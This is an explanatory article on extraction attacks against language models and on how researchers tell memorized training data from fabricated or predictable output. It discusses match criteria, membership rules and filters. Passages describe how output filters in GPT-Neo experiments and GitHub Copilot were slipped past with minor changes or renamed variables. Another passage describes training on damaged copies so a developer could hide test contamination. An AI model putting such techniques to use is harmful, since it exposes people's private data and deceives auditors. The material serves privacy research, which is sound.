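# Telling memorized training data from fabrication in extraction attacks on language models

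## What an extraction claim says and how it can be false

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, the training data, by adjusting its numerical weights until it predicts the next word well. Some of those documents contain phone numbers, home addresses or whole copyrighted chapters, and the finished model can sometimes output pieces of them word for word. In an extraction attack, someone sends the model an input text, the prompt, to get it to output such pieces. Researchers run these attacks to estimate how much private material a model could reveal. Any such estimate depends on where each output came from, which researchers can't determine from the output alone.

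In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), journalist Matt Novak describes asking several chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave him a real number that he had used for many years but had since given up. That number, and an old address that ChatGPT also supplied, appeared in a PDF of a public-records request he had made to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016. When he asked for another number for a Matt Novak in California, ChatGPT gave him one that belonged to a different man of the same name.

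Novak's account suggests that ChatGPT found the PDF by searching the web while it was answering. If so, the model's weights need not have contained his number, and this may not be a leak of training data. Taking the PDF offline would then cut off the source, but it would not remove a number stored in the weights.

### Where a phone number can come from

A model without a search tool can produce a phone number in several ways. People worry most about memorization, in which the model holds information about a particular training text and so gives that text a higher probability than general predictability explains. Extraction means getting the model to output such a text. This is serious for the number's owner because anyone who finds a working prompt can obtain the number, and deleting the original document doesn't change an existing model.

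The number may instead be a fabrication, output that looks like a real record but matches nothing in the training data. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model whose training data includes emails from the energy company Enron. They sent it 5,000 prompts like "please send an email to" and kept every distinct string formatted as an email address or a phone number. On average over three runs, the model wrote 1,632 email addresses, of which 27 occurred in the Enron emails, and 939 phone numbers, of which 15 did. Counting every well-formed string as a leak would have given about sixty times the verified figure.

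Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a statistical explanation for this sort of output. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. No pattern links a person to a birthday, so a model cannot work the date out from other facts, and it has little to learn from if the date occurs only once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, their analysis predicts that a model with only its initial training will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Phone numbers are mostly arbitrary in the same way. A fabricated number does not disclose anyone's record, though a wrong number can still cause harm. Novak mentions a software developer in Israel who began to receive customer-service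 calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number.

A correct phone number in a model's output reveals little when most of its digits are already in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave multilingual models the passage that preceded each phone number in the training data and checked whether they produced the number. The largest model, mGPT3-13B, produced 118 numbers correctly, 0.23% of those tested. By the team's measure of overlap, the prompt contained 85% of the number on average when the model succeeded and 18% when it failed. Many of the correct numbers were fax numbers, or extensions that differed by a digit or two from one in the prompt.

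The remaining case is generic completion, in which output matches training text but is predictable enough that a model trained without that text would also produce it. Given an employee's name and the company's usual format, a model can easily guess first.last@enron.com, and the guess may well be correct. Makhlouf and colleagues still treat such an address as leaked, because the model reveals a real person's contact detail regardless of how it produced it. Luo and colleagues argue that counting it as memorization inflates the privacy risk. The disagreement is partly about what one wants to know. The person exposed has reason to care whether the address is right. A developer deciding whether to delete that person's emails from the training data needs to know whether deletion would help. It would do little if the model can work out the address from the person's name and the format of colleagues'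 addresses.

### Tokens and generation probability

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. In an example from Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the token after "Harry" might be "Potter" or "Truman", depending on the probabilities and the rule for picking. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the output can differ from run to run.

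The generation probability of a string is the probability that the model outputs that string after a given prompt. To find it, one multiplies the probabilities of the string's tokens, each taken with the prompt and all earlier tokens in place:

P(y₁y₂y₃ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × P(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂)

Suppose the prompt is "My phone number is" and the string is 555-6789, made up of, say, the three tokens "555", "-" and "6789". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 in turn, the generation probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09, so sampling will print this number in about nine runs out of a hundred. But if the token "1234" has a probability of 0.3 at the last step, greedy decoding will print 555-1234 every time, and an evaluator who looks only at that output will not see the real number.

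### Discoverable extraction

The most common test, which researchers now call discoverable extraction, starts with a text known to be in the training data. An evaluator splits the text into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the exact suffix. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if there is a k-token string p such that p followed directly by s occurs in the training data, and the model produces s from p under greedy decoding. In the paper's experiments, s was always 50 tokens long, about 25 words.

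In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) applied the same idea to 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Pythia-6.9b, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), completed 13.6% of them exactly, or about 66. Pythia-160m, the smallest model they tried, completed 2.7%. The test conditions favour extraction, because the evaluator supplies the exact words that preceded the target, which a real attacker rarely has. The rates also don't show how many of the 66 a model could have pieced together from a name or a similar number in the preceding text.

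Carlini and colleagues tried to measure how much of their result came from generic completion. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model of similar size with different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the test sequences, mostly number series, repeated tokens and common phrases, while GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40%. Predictability therefore doesn't explain most of the 40%. The 6% is only a rough estimate of how much was predictable, since both models were trained on internet text and some passages may have been in both training sets. The 40% also doesn't describe the training data as a whole, because the researchers deliberately filled the test set with text that occurs many times in it.

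### Two assertions in one

A person who reports an extraction claims that the string was in the training data and that the model produced it because it was there. Each claim needs its own evidence. A search of the training data can settle the first without showing why the model produced the string. The fax numbers, for example, were in the training data and the model printed them, but the prompt accounts for most of the digits.

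An exact-match search can also miss memorized text. Lemley and Cooper describe how Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given a short snippet from its opening. The reference copy came from a collection of pirated e-books in the model's training data. It was the British edition, which has "mum" where the model wrote "mom", so a search of it for the exact output fails at every such word. Memorization is still the only reasonable explanation for 304 pages of near-exact text. Whether the American wording counts as part of the training data depends on the rule for deciding when two texts are the same.

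A model can output real text even when neither assertion is true. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) borrowed a procedure in which a computer searches for a prompt that elicits a chosen sentence, and succeeds if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. They succeeded with Llama 2 13B on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt had 22 tokens, one fewer than the remark, and contained several of the remark's words.

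Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) write in *SoK* that a correct answer to a factual question does not show whether the model memorized it, reasoned its way to it or hallucinated it. They add that reasoning and hallucination are unlikely sources of personal identifiers, social security numbers and long verbatim passages. That seems right for long passages, but the later findings on fax numbers and company email formats are reason for more caution about contact details, because a model can more easily produce a short string with a known format from the prompt and the pattern, without having memorized it.

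### The "repeat after me" experiment

Cooper and colleagues built a deliberately extreme case in which the first assertion is true and the second is unsupported. They used OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, whose training data is public. They took 3,000 Wikipedia entries from that data (members) and 3,000 from after its cutoff date (non-members). Each prompt contained the first 50 tokens of one entry and told the model to repeat them word for word. The researchers used greedy decoding and accepted only a character-exact match.

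The model reproduced 70.1% of the members (95% confidence interval 68.4 to 71.7) and 70.6% of the non-members (69.0 to 72.3). The intervals largely overlap.

An evaluator who tested only members would have found about 2,100 verbatim reproductions of training text and might have concluded that the model had memorized 70% of the sample. But the model reproduced text it cannot have memorized just as well, so success on this test is not evidence for or against memorization. OLMo may have memorized some of those entries, but a prompt that contains the answer cannot show whether it did. An early extraction study from 2021 excluded such prompts. Cooper and colleagues prefer to keep the comparison with unseen text because it also catches copying that nobody thought to prohibit. The comparison can also be used to calculate how high a generation probability must be to support an extraction claim.

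### When a test finds nothing

A model may have memorized a text even if attempts to extract it fail. The record of Richard Kadrey's lawsuit against Meta establishes that his novel *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of the company's Llama models. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the novel's opening sentences, tried prompts of various lengths, and never got a near-verbatim passage back. The output did contain the names James Stark and Sandman Slim, which were not in the prompt, so the model had retained something about the book. It remains unknown whether the model had also memorized passages that another prompt would extract.

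Prompt length alone can greatly change how much memorized text can be extracted. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. Greedy decoding also misses cases that repeated sampling would reveal, and a commercial chatbot may have a filter that blocks memorized text before it reaches the user.

A test can therefore give a false positive, by labeling a text as memorized when the model never saw it, or a false negative, by missing a text that the model did memorize. False positives inflate the reported privacy risk, and false negatives deflate it. Researchers in this field generally accept more false negatives to avoid false positives, because they consider overclaiming the worse mistake. That preference makes sense for someone publishing a finding of memorization. It suits a company checking a model before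 release less well, because a strict test can find no memorization in a model that prints customers' phone numbers when given a longer prompt.

Both errors can affect a single figure. Makhlouf and colleagues excluded many fabricated addresses by counting only the 27 that occur in the Enron emails. But those emails are a small part of GPT-Neo's training data, and real addresses from the rest of it were recorded as unverified. The model therefore printed at least 27 real addresses from its training data, but it may have memorized fewer than 27, because some may be correct guesses based on a name and a company's address format.

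## When a string counts as part of the training data

Searching all of a model's training data avoids the gap in the Enron test, which left real addresses from elsewhere in the data unverified. But the evaluator first has to decide what counts as the same text. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) gives the example of a writer who sues an AI developer because its model completed his article word for word. The developer has to hand over its 10 trillion tokens of training data. The writer can search for his exact sentences, but the data might contain only a paraphrase, a copy with different capitalization or a Chinese translation.

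### Searching a training set

Scanning 10 trillion tokens for every output would be slow, so researchers first build an index such as a suffix array, which lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Passages that start with the same words end up next to each other. A computer can then find a string by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. With 10 trillion positions, this takes about 44 steps. The search shows with certainty whether the exact string is in the data, but it will miss a passage that differs by even an extra space or a different kind of dash.

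MinHash, a method for near-duplicates, finds documents that overlap without being identical. It breaks each document into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, and gives every distinct n-gram an effectively random number. The computer keeps only the smallest number from each document. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in two documents, then

P(same smallest number) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

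The right-hand side is the number of shared n-grams divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two documents together. The formula holds because the smallest number overall is equally likely to belong to any n-gram, and the two documents have the same smallest number only if it belongs to a shared one. The computer repeats this with, say, 200 different numberings. If two documents match on 160 of them, their overlap is about 80%. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups documents by parts of these results, so that the computer compares only likely pairs.

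MinHash works well for matching two copies of a web page with different headers, but poorly for finding one phone number in two otherwise unrelated pages, because the shared n-grams are a tiny fraction of the total. To find near-copies of a short passage, one can slide a window of the same length across the data and count the differences at every position. This takes so much computing time that Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did it for only six passages in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. Comparing texts by meaning could catch paraphrases, but Liu and colleagues think it would take too much computation for trillions of tokens.

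### One sentence under several rules

Most rules rely on n-grams. Liu and colleagues count a text as part of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in the data. When n equals the length of the text, only an exact copy counts, and smaller values also allow partial copies. Developers have chosen different values. To check whether test questions had leaked into the training data, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters for GPT-4, while Meta looked for shared runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3.

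Cooper and colleagues define membership by distance instead. A common choice is edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. A string s is a member at tolerance ε if the training data contain some string y of the same length with

d(y, s) ≤ ε

where d is the distance. A tolerance of 0 requires an exact copy.

Suppose a model outputs "Please call Dana Reyes at 555-0142 before noon on Friday", and the training data contain one of these two sentences:

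- A: "Please call Dana Reyes on 555-0142 before noon on Friday"
- B: "Please call Dana Reyes at 555-0199 before noon on Friday"

If each word counts as one token, and so does the phone number, the rules give these answers:

| Rule | Data contain A | Data contain B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of all 10 tokens | Non-member | Non-member |
| Shared run of 8 tokens | Non-member | Non-member |
| Shared run of 5 tokens | Member | Member |
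| At most 1 edit | Member | Member |
| Same phone number | Member | Non-member |

If the data contain A, the model has disclosed a real number, but the first two rules miss it. If they contain B, the model has invented the number, but the next two rules still count it as a leak. The general-purpose rules can't separate these cases because they give a preposition the same weight as a phone number. Searching the data for the number alone separates them, and Makhlouf and colleagues did the equivalent when they searched the Enron emails for each address. That rule can also fail, because 555-0142 might appear in the data next to somebody else's name.

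The answer also depends on whether the search compares characters or tokens. Liu and colleagues give the example of "This is a string, or is it?" and "this Is a sTRIng, or is It?", which the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2 splits into sequences that share hardly any tokens. A character search that ignores capitalization finds a perfect match, but a search by token n-grams may find nothing.

Near-copies are common enough to affect results. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in The Pile, the public text collection used to train GPT-Neo and Pythia, 10% of the sequences repeated 32 times had more than 32 additional near-copies. These counts are minimums, because the search covered only sequences that were themselves duplicated. A researcher who counts only exact copies might therefore report that a model memorized a passage after 32 repetitions when it had been trained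 on more than 64 exact or near copies.

### Deleting the text and training again

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can still complete a text that has been removed from its training data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then ran a discoverable-extraction test, prompting the models with the first 25 tokens of every training document and checking whether they produced the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 of these sequences.

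The researchers deleted those 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on what was left. In the mildest version they deleted only exact copies. In the stricter versions they deleted every 50-token window that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any of the sequences. The results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model were:

| Deleted from the training data | Share of all tokens deleted | Deleted sequences still completed |
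|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| Windows sharing 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Windows sharing 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Windows sharing 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

The other model sizes gave similar figures, as did a test with 100-token sequences, 43% of which the model still completed after exact copies were deleted. The team also repeated the exact-copy test with five models trained on the same reduced data. Each completed between 40% and 44% of the deleted sequences, typically about 62,000, but only 34,185 sequences were completed by all five. One retrained model is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would still complete any particular passage after its exact copies were deleted.

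Many of the strings the model still reproduced after researchers deleted exact copies from its training data were familiar texts or templates. The researchers had deleted one version of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, for instance, but other pages quoted it with a different introduction or without a comma. A genealogy website used the same wording in its questions about where the Irish McSweeney family and the English Ragsdale family came from. The prompt supplied the surname, and the model could learn the rest from other families' pages.

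Short overlaps were enough in some cases. A table giving the land area of Raymond, Mississippi survived the 10-token filter. The similar texts the researchers found were tables for other places, with the same labels but different figures between them. The strings that survived the 5-token filter were mostly patterns such as the alphabet, the ten times table and alphabetical lists of US states, but one was a list of presidents with their years in office. Those names and dates can't be worked out from a pattern, so the model must have learned them from text that passed the filter.

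The near-copy explanation has limited direct support. The team found near-copies of all six passages mentioned above, but it accepted anything fewer than 20 edits away, which is generous for a passage of 50 tokens. For the rest, it relied on reading samples and on indirect measures, such as whether GPT-2 XL also completed the sequence, a check similar to the GPT-2 comparison by Carlini and colleagues. As the filter became stricter, GPT-2 XL completed a larger share of the passages that remained, which is consistent with a shift towards predictable text.

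The researchers found no case of a model composing a long, unpredictable passage when its training data contained no closely similar text. This supports treating long, unpredictable passages as evidence of memorization. But the largest model they retrained had 2.8 billion parameters, and much larger models may be able to reconstruct more from loosely similar text.

### Fine-tuning on damaged copies

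In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to make models complete a text without training on an intact copy. Their main targets were an excerpt from a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and part of a Google announcement about a quantum chip. Each was about 250 tokens long and very probably too recent for the models to have seen. The researchers made 2,000 damaged copies of each text, though they usually needed fewer than 1,000. They then fine-tuned existing models on these copies, which means they briefly continued training the models on this new material alone.

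The models mostly failed to complete the text when the researchers cut it into overlapping 25-token pieces and surrounded them with random tokens. Even with 100-token pieces, only some succeeded. Replacing scattered tokens with random ones worked far better. When the researchers replaced about half the tokens in each copy, even the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) completed the text word for word. Randomly changing the case of letters also worked, although the completion could come out entirely in lower case.

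The method works because the damage differs from copy to copy. A token missing from one copy is present in about half of the others, while the random replacements rarely repeat, so only the original text is consistent enough for the model to learn. Larger models generally did better with the same kind of copies. A dishonest developer could use this method to train a model on test questions and still report no n-gram overlap with the test.

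### Whether a near-copy is a member

Cooper and colleagues object to using such results as evidence against extraction. They argue that a near-duplicate of a training text is in effect a member, because the model has seen the content. On this view, a retrained model that completes the Sixth Amendment is reproducing memorized text, and the passage was wrongly labeled a non-member. They add that the failure of one extraction procedure has no bearing on claims from another procedure that has a proper baseline.

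The two papers agree more than this exchange suggests, and the computer scientist Percy Liang is an author of both. Liu and colleagues attribute the survivors to near-copies and predictable patterns, and they report a high overlap between membership and successful completion. A draft passage in Liu's slides calls completion "strong evidence" of membership. Their criticism in the paper is mainly of the n-gram rule.

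Cooper and colleagues also say that the retraining study did not remove near-duplicates from the sequences it treated as non-members. That description is fair for the 40% result but less fair for the 5-token filter, which deleted nearly a third of the training data to remove partial copies.

Cooper and colleagues consider membership well defined once an evaluator has chosen a distance and a tolerance. Liu and colleagues disagree. They believe that even a better measure of distance would not fix the definition, because the way a developer prepares the data can pass on information about a text that a comparison of individual passages misses.

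The damaged copies support Liu and colleagues on this point. Replacing half the tokens in a 50-token passage leaves it about 25 edits from the original. Cooper and colleagues allow 5 edits in 50 tokens in their near-verbatim tests. At that tolerance, the original would not count as part of the training data, even though the model learned to reproduce it from that data. A tolerance of 25 would include the original, but also a great deal of text that is only similar in form.

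But such data are unlikely to arise by accident, and the researchers failed to produce the effect with natural text. The loophole matters most to someone auditing a developer who has a reason to cheat. For an ordinary extraction test, the position of Cooper and colleagues seems more useful, with one reservation about personal records. Customer records that differ by one token may belong to different people, even though a one-comma difference between versions of the Sixth Amendment leaves the content the same.

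### How the rule changes the reported risk

A rule that counts only exact matches makes real leaks look like fabrications. For example, an evaluator who searched the training data of the model retrained without exact copies would find none of the roughly 60,000 sequences that the model still completed, and might conclude that the model had invented them. A search can miss a phone number just because it has dots in the training data and dashes in the output. These misses make the reported privacy risk too low. A developer who deletes only exact copies of someone's record may also wrongly assume that the model can no longer produce it.

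Missed near-copies of training data can also distort a comparison with unseen text. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages they presumed the model had not seen from Wikipedia entries dated after its training cutoff. On checking closely, they found that 12 contained older text that counted as training data. Some of these had very high generation probabilities, which raised the score other passages needed to count as memorized. After the researchers removed the 12, their strictest estimate of the share of training passages memorized rose from 0.44% to 3.06%.

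A loose rule has the opposite effect, because ordinary language is full of short repeated phrases. That is why the 5-token filter deleted so much of the training data in the retraining experiment. An invented phone number in a common sentence such as "please call me back on" would pass a 5-token test, and the evaluator would wrongly report a leak. A rule of one or two tokens is useless, because almost any continuation that short probably occurs somewhere in the training data, as Cooper and colleagues point out.

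For personal records, a sensible matching rule is strict about the sensitive detail and lenient about the surrounding words. An evaluator could search for 555-0142, ignoring spaces and punctuation, then check whose name appears beside it in the data. This would correctly classify both versions of the Dana Reyes sentence.

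## Exact and approximate matches

In most extraction tests, the evaluator already knows which text should follow the prompt and only has to decide whether the model's output is close enough to it. The rule for deciding this is called the match criterion. Researchers use at least six criteria, and the same output can count as a match under one but not another.

### Six ways to compare two texts

Let s be the true suffix and g the model's output, with |s| and |g| for their lengths. The strictest common criterion is a 50-token verbatim match, in which every token has to be the same:

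g₁ = s₁, g₂ = s₂, …, g₅₀ = s₅₀

Normalized edit distance divides the number of edits that separate the two texts by the length of the longer one, counted in characters or in tokens:

D(g, s) = edits(g, s) / max(|g|, |s|)

Identical texts score 0, and texts with nothing in common score 1.

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how closely a translation follows a reference. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the shares of the output's runs of one, two, three and four tokens that also occur in the true suffix. If the texts are equally long, then

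BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A perfect copy scores 1, and researchers usually count a score of 0.75 or more as a match. A penalty lowers the score of any output shorter than the suffix.

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run that appears in both texts. A related score, ROUGE-L, allows gaps. If L is the largest number of words that appear in both texts in the same order, then

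ROUGE-L = 2L / (|g| + |s|)

Token overlap is the share of tokens that agree. In its simplest form, it compares the texts position by position:

overlap = (number of positions i where gᵢ = sᵢ) / |s|

One extra word near the start can ruin this score, because it moves every later word out of place. Some versions therefore ignore position.

The last criterion counts only words that belong to a matching run of at least k words, often five:

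coverage = (words of s inside shared runs of k or more words) / |s|

### One record under every criterion

Suppose the training data contain this invented record:

"Dana Reyes has moved to 14 Alder Court in Salem and her new phone number is 555-0142 until the spring"

One model reproduces it but writes the number as 555.0142. Another keeps the hyphen but gets the last digit wrong and writes 555-0143. If each word counts as one token, and so does the phone number, the scores are:

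| Criterion | Right number, new format (555.0142) | Wrong digit (555-0143) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the whole record | No | No |
| Normalized edit distance (characters) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BLEU | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Longest common substring | 16 of 20 words | 16 of 20 words |
| ROUGE-L | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Token overlap | 95% | 95% |
| Words in matching runs of five or more | 80% | 80% |

Exact matching rejects both outputs, which understates the privacy risk because the first number is real. At the usual thresholds, the approximate criteria accept both, including the invented second number, and so overstate the risk. Changing the threshold can't separate the two outputs because they have the same scores.

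The usual thresholds would accept much larger errors. Replacing all seven digits of the phone number takes at most seven edits in a record of 101 characters, which is within a 10% limit on edit distance. A 50-token suffix with ten wrong tokens in a row, enough to cover a phone number and a street address, still has a BLEU score of 0.76.

Approximate criteria can also miss real leaks. If a model printed the whole record in capitals, only "14" and the phone number would match, and the BLEU score would be zero. Ignoring formatting and requiring an exact match on the phone number solves this problem, as it does in a search of the training data.

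### What an exact-match filter let through

The best-known case against exact matching is *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that runs as the model generates text. If the next token would complete a ten-token sequence that occurs at least ten times in The Pile, the filter removes that token and the model has to use another.

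Without the filter, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed more than 12,000 training passages exactly. With it, the model completed four, all of which occurred too rarely in the data to be on the list. But many outputs that failed the exact-match test were still close to the training text. The model's next choice was often a misspelling, a different space or "&" in place of "and", and it then continued the memorized passage. BLEU scores against the true text stayed around 0.6.

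The team found the same weakness in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. When the prompt used French variable names, Copilot reproduced a famous function from the video game Quake with its variables renamed, and the filter didn't stop it. The whole Dana Reyes record is only 101 characters long, so a 150-character rule would miss it even if every character were right.

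These results show that a count of exact matches can fall to nearly zero while the model still outputs memorized text. They provide less evidence about personal records. Many of the closest surviving matches were lists of numbers, and the filter forces a change roughly once in every ten tokens. If the changed token is part of a phone number, the output no longer discloses that number.

Ippolito and colleagues proposed classifying a passage as memorized if its BLEU score is above 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. This method counted up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching. The paper is not entirely consistent about how reliable the threshold is. They write in an appendix that every example above it showed unambiguous memorization, but they warn in the main text that people might not agree with every case and that a defence built on it could produce many false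 positives. The paper also calls its formula for normalized edit distance "EditSim", even though a low value means that the texts are similar.

Researchers still use the 0.75 threshold. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) finds about three times as many memorized sequences with it as with exact matching, and reports memorization rates of 7.2% for The Stack (computer code) and 1.9% for WildChat (chatbot conversations). *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the threshold to continuations of only 20 tokens. At that length, a continuation with one wrong token still passes, as the Dana Reyes record shows.

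### Partial memorization

A model may have memorized most of a number and still get it wrong from the first digit. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) gives the example of a training text that reads "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Prompted with "Alice's ID is", the model prints nine zeros. If someone corrects the first digit to 1, the model continues correctly with 23 456 but then prints 666. If someone also corrects the first of those last three digits to 7, the model finishes with 89, so two corrections are enough to recover all nine digits.

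Their measure counts these corrections. For a suffix of n tokens, k is the number of positions where the model's first choice is not the true token, given the prefix and all the true tokens before that position. Here k is 2 and n is 9. A match is exact when k is 0.

The difference matters for privacy. Someone who knew that two digits were wrong, but not which two, would have to try 81 pairs of replacement digits for each of 36 pairs of positions. That is 2,916 candidates, compared with a billion possible nine-digit numbers. Edit distance would not show this, because it is measured between the true number and nine zeros, which differ in every digit.

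Picking the right candidate requires more information. Chen and Shokri compared the model's token probabilities with those of a reference model and chose tokens that had unusually high probability under the first model by comparison. This recovered some ten-token suffixes that needed one or two corrections.

They also report that about 90% of training sequences are partially memorized. That figure is hard to interpret as a privacy risk, because a sequence falls outside exact memorization whether it needs one correction or ten. A low k doesn't prove memorization either, since a model can often predict the next word of an ordinary sentence it has never seen. The measure is more informative for an ID number, whose digits the model could get only from its training data.

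### The probability of any near-copy

A single output also says little about how often a model would produce some slightly altered version of a text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the generation probabilities of all the versions within a chosen distance:

P(near-copy) = sum of P(v | prefix) over every v with d(v, s) ≤ ε

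They mostly allowed up to five token edits in a 50-token suffix, which gives far too many versions to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change just one or two tokens. Estimating their total probability by sampling is also slow, since reliably measuring a probability of one in a thousand takes about 100,000 outputs.

A form of beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once, can estimate the probability that a model generates a near-copy of the true suffix. At each step, the search extends each of 20 partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable of the 800 results. At the last step, it keeps all 800, picks out those within five edits of the true suffix, and adds their probabilities. The search can miss near-copies, so the true probability may be higher than this sum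 but can't be lower. The search takes about as much computing time as drawing 20 samples.

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% probability of producing the exact text and at least a 72% probability of producing a near-copy. Its greedy output was a near-copy, so a standard exact-match test would have recorded a failure.

The team also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The share of passages that counted as extracted depended on both the criterion and the way of generating text:

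| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The same tests on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the training cutoff gave rates close to zero. The extra matches are therefore unlikely to be ordinary predictable text.

With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* counted as extracted only when near-copies were allowed. For 1,289 of them, the probability of an exact copy was zero because the researchers let the model choose only among its 40 most probable tokens at each step, and at least one token of the original text was not among them. In one case, the only difference was a space after a dash, and the model produced a near-copy with a probability of 78%.

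This is strong evidence that exact matching misses a lot of memorized prose. But five edits are too many to allow in a personal record, since a model could replace a whole phone number within that limit. The comparison with unseen passages wouldn't reveal that mistake, because it tests whether the model memorized the passage, and the model may well have memorized everything except the number.

### Matching by meaning

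All of these criteria compare wording, but Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared meaning in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They tried to recover the examples that developers use late in training to teach a model to follow instructions, reason and solve mathematical problems. To find matches, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They conservatively estimate that approximate string matching would have missed at least 90% of the data they could extract, because trivial differences lowered its scores.

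This criterion suits their purpose because someone who wants to copy a developer's training examples can use a reworded mathematical problem almost as well as the original. The researchers recovered much of a model's performance by training another model on the extracted data. The criterion works poorly for phone numbers, because two sentences that differ by one digit mean almost the same thing. It can also match two texts on the same subject that have no common source.

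*Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorization, includes a test that separates memory of wording from memory of meaning. The researchers put one of two paraphrases into the training data and check whether the model gives that one the higher probability. A model that had learned only the meaning would do so about half the time. For longer passages, they compare 100-token continuations with the original by exact match and ROUGE-L.

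### From 0% to 54% on the same outputs

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, gave a model the first half of each of 145 sequences and scored the best of eight attempts at each. The number of sequences counted as extracted depended on the match criterion. No output matched exactly, but three sequences (2.07%) counted as extracted at a threshold of 80% token overlap, and 79 (54.48%) did at 50%.

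The average overlap was 45%, so the 50% threshold falls where many of the scores are, and raising or lowering it slightly could change the headline figure of 54% a lot. That figure is also not a memorization rate, because common words and predictable phrases contribute to overlap, and the test doesn't show how many unseen sequences would reach 50% with eight attempts. The exact-match result is easier to interpret, but it applies only to this test. With no successes in 145 sequences, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

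Zhang and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate a method that changes a model's internal activity during generation to stop it from reproducing training text. In another experiment, with Pythia-2.8B, a weak version of the method cut exact reproduction from 53.5% to 24.8%, but the share of outputs that were similar in meaning but not exact rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from turning exact copies into near-copies, much as Ippolito and colleagues' filter did. Stronger versions reduced both figures.

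### Five-word runs in books

The choice of run length has caused a dispute about how much of a copyrighted book a model can reproduce. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from other books and generated 100 outputs for each excerpt. After removing phrases already in the summary, they counted every run of at least five words that matched any part of the book. The score is the percentage of the book's words that these runs together cover.

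After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models covered 48.5% of books by other authors on average. The researchers also sorted the covered words by the length of the longest run that contained them:

| Length of run | Share of covered words |
|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% |
| 10 to 19 words | 11.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% |

A ten-word minimum would thus remove about three-quarters of the reported coverage.

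In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues list this study among those that use matches too short to distinguish memorization from predictability. They found many false positives even with ten-token completions, and object that such studies report short matches without a matched comparison. Pooling 100 outputs and searching the whole book also gives ordinary phrases many chances to match.

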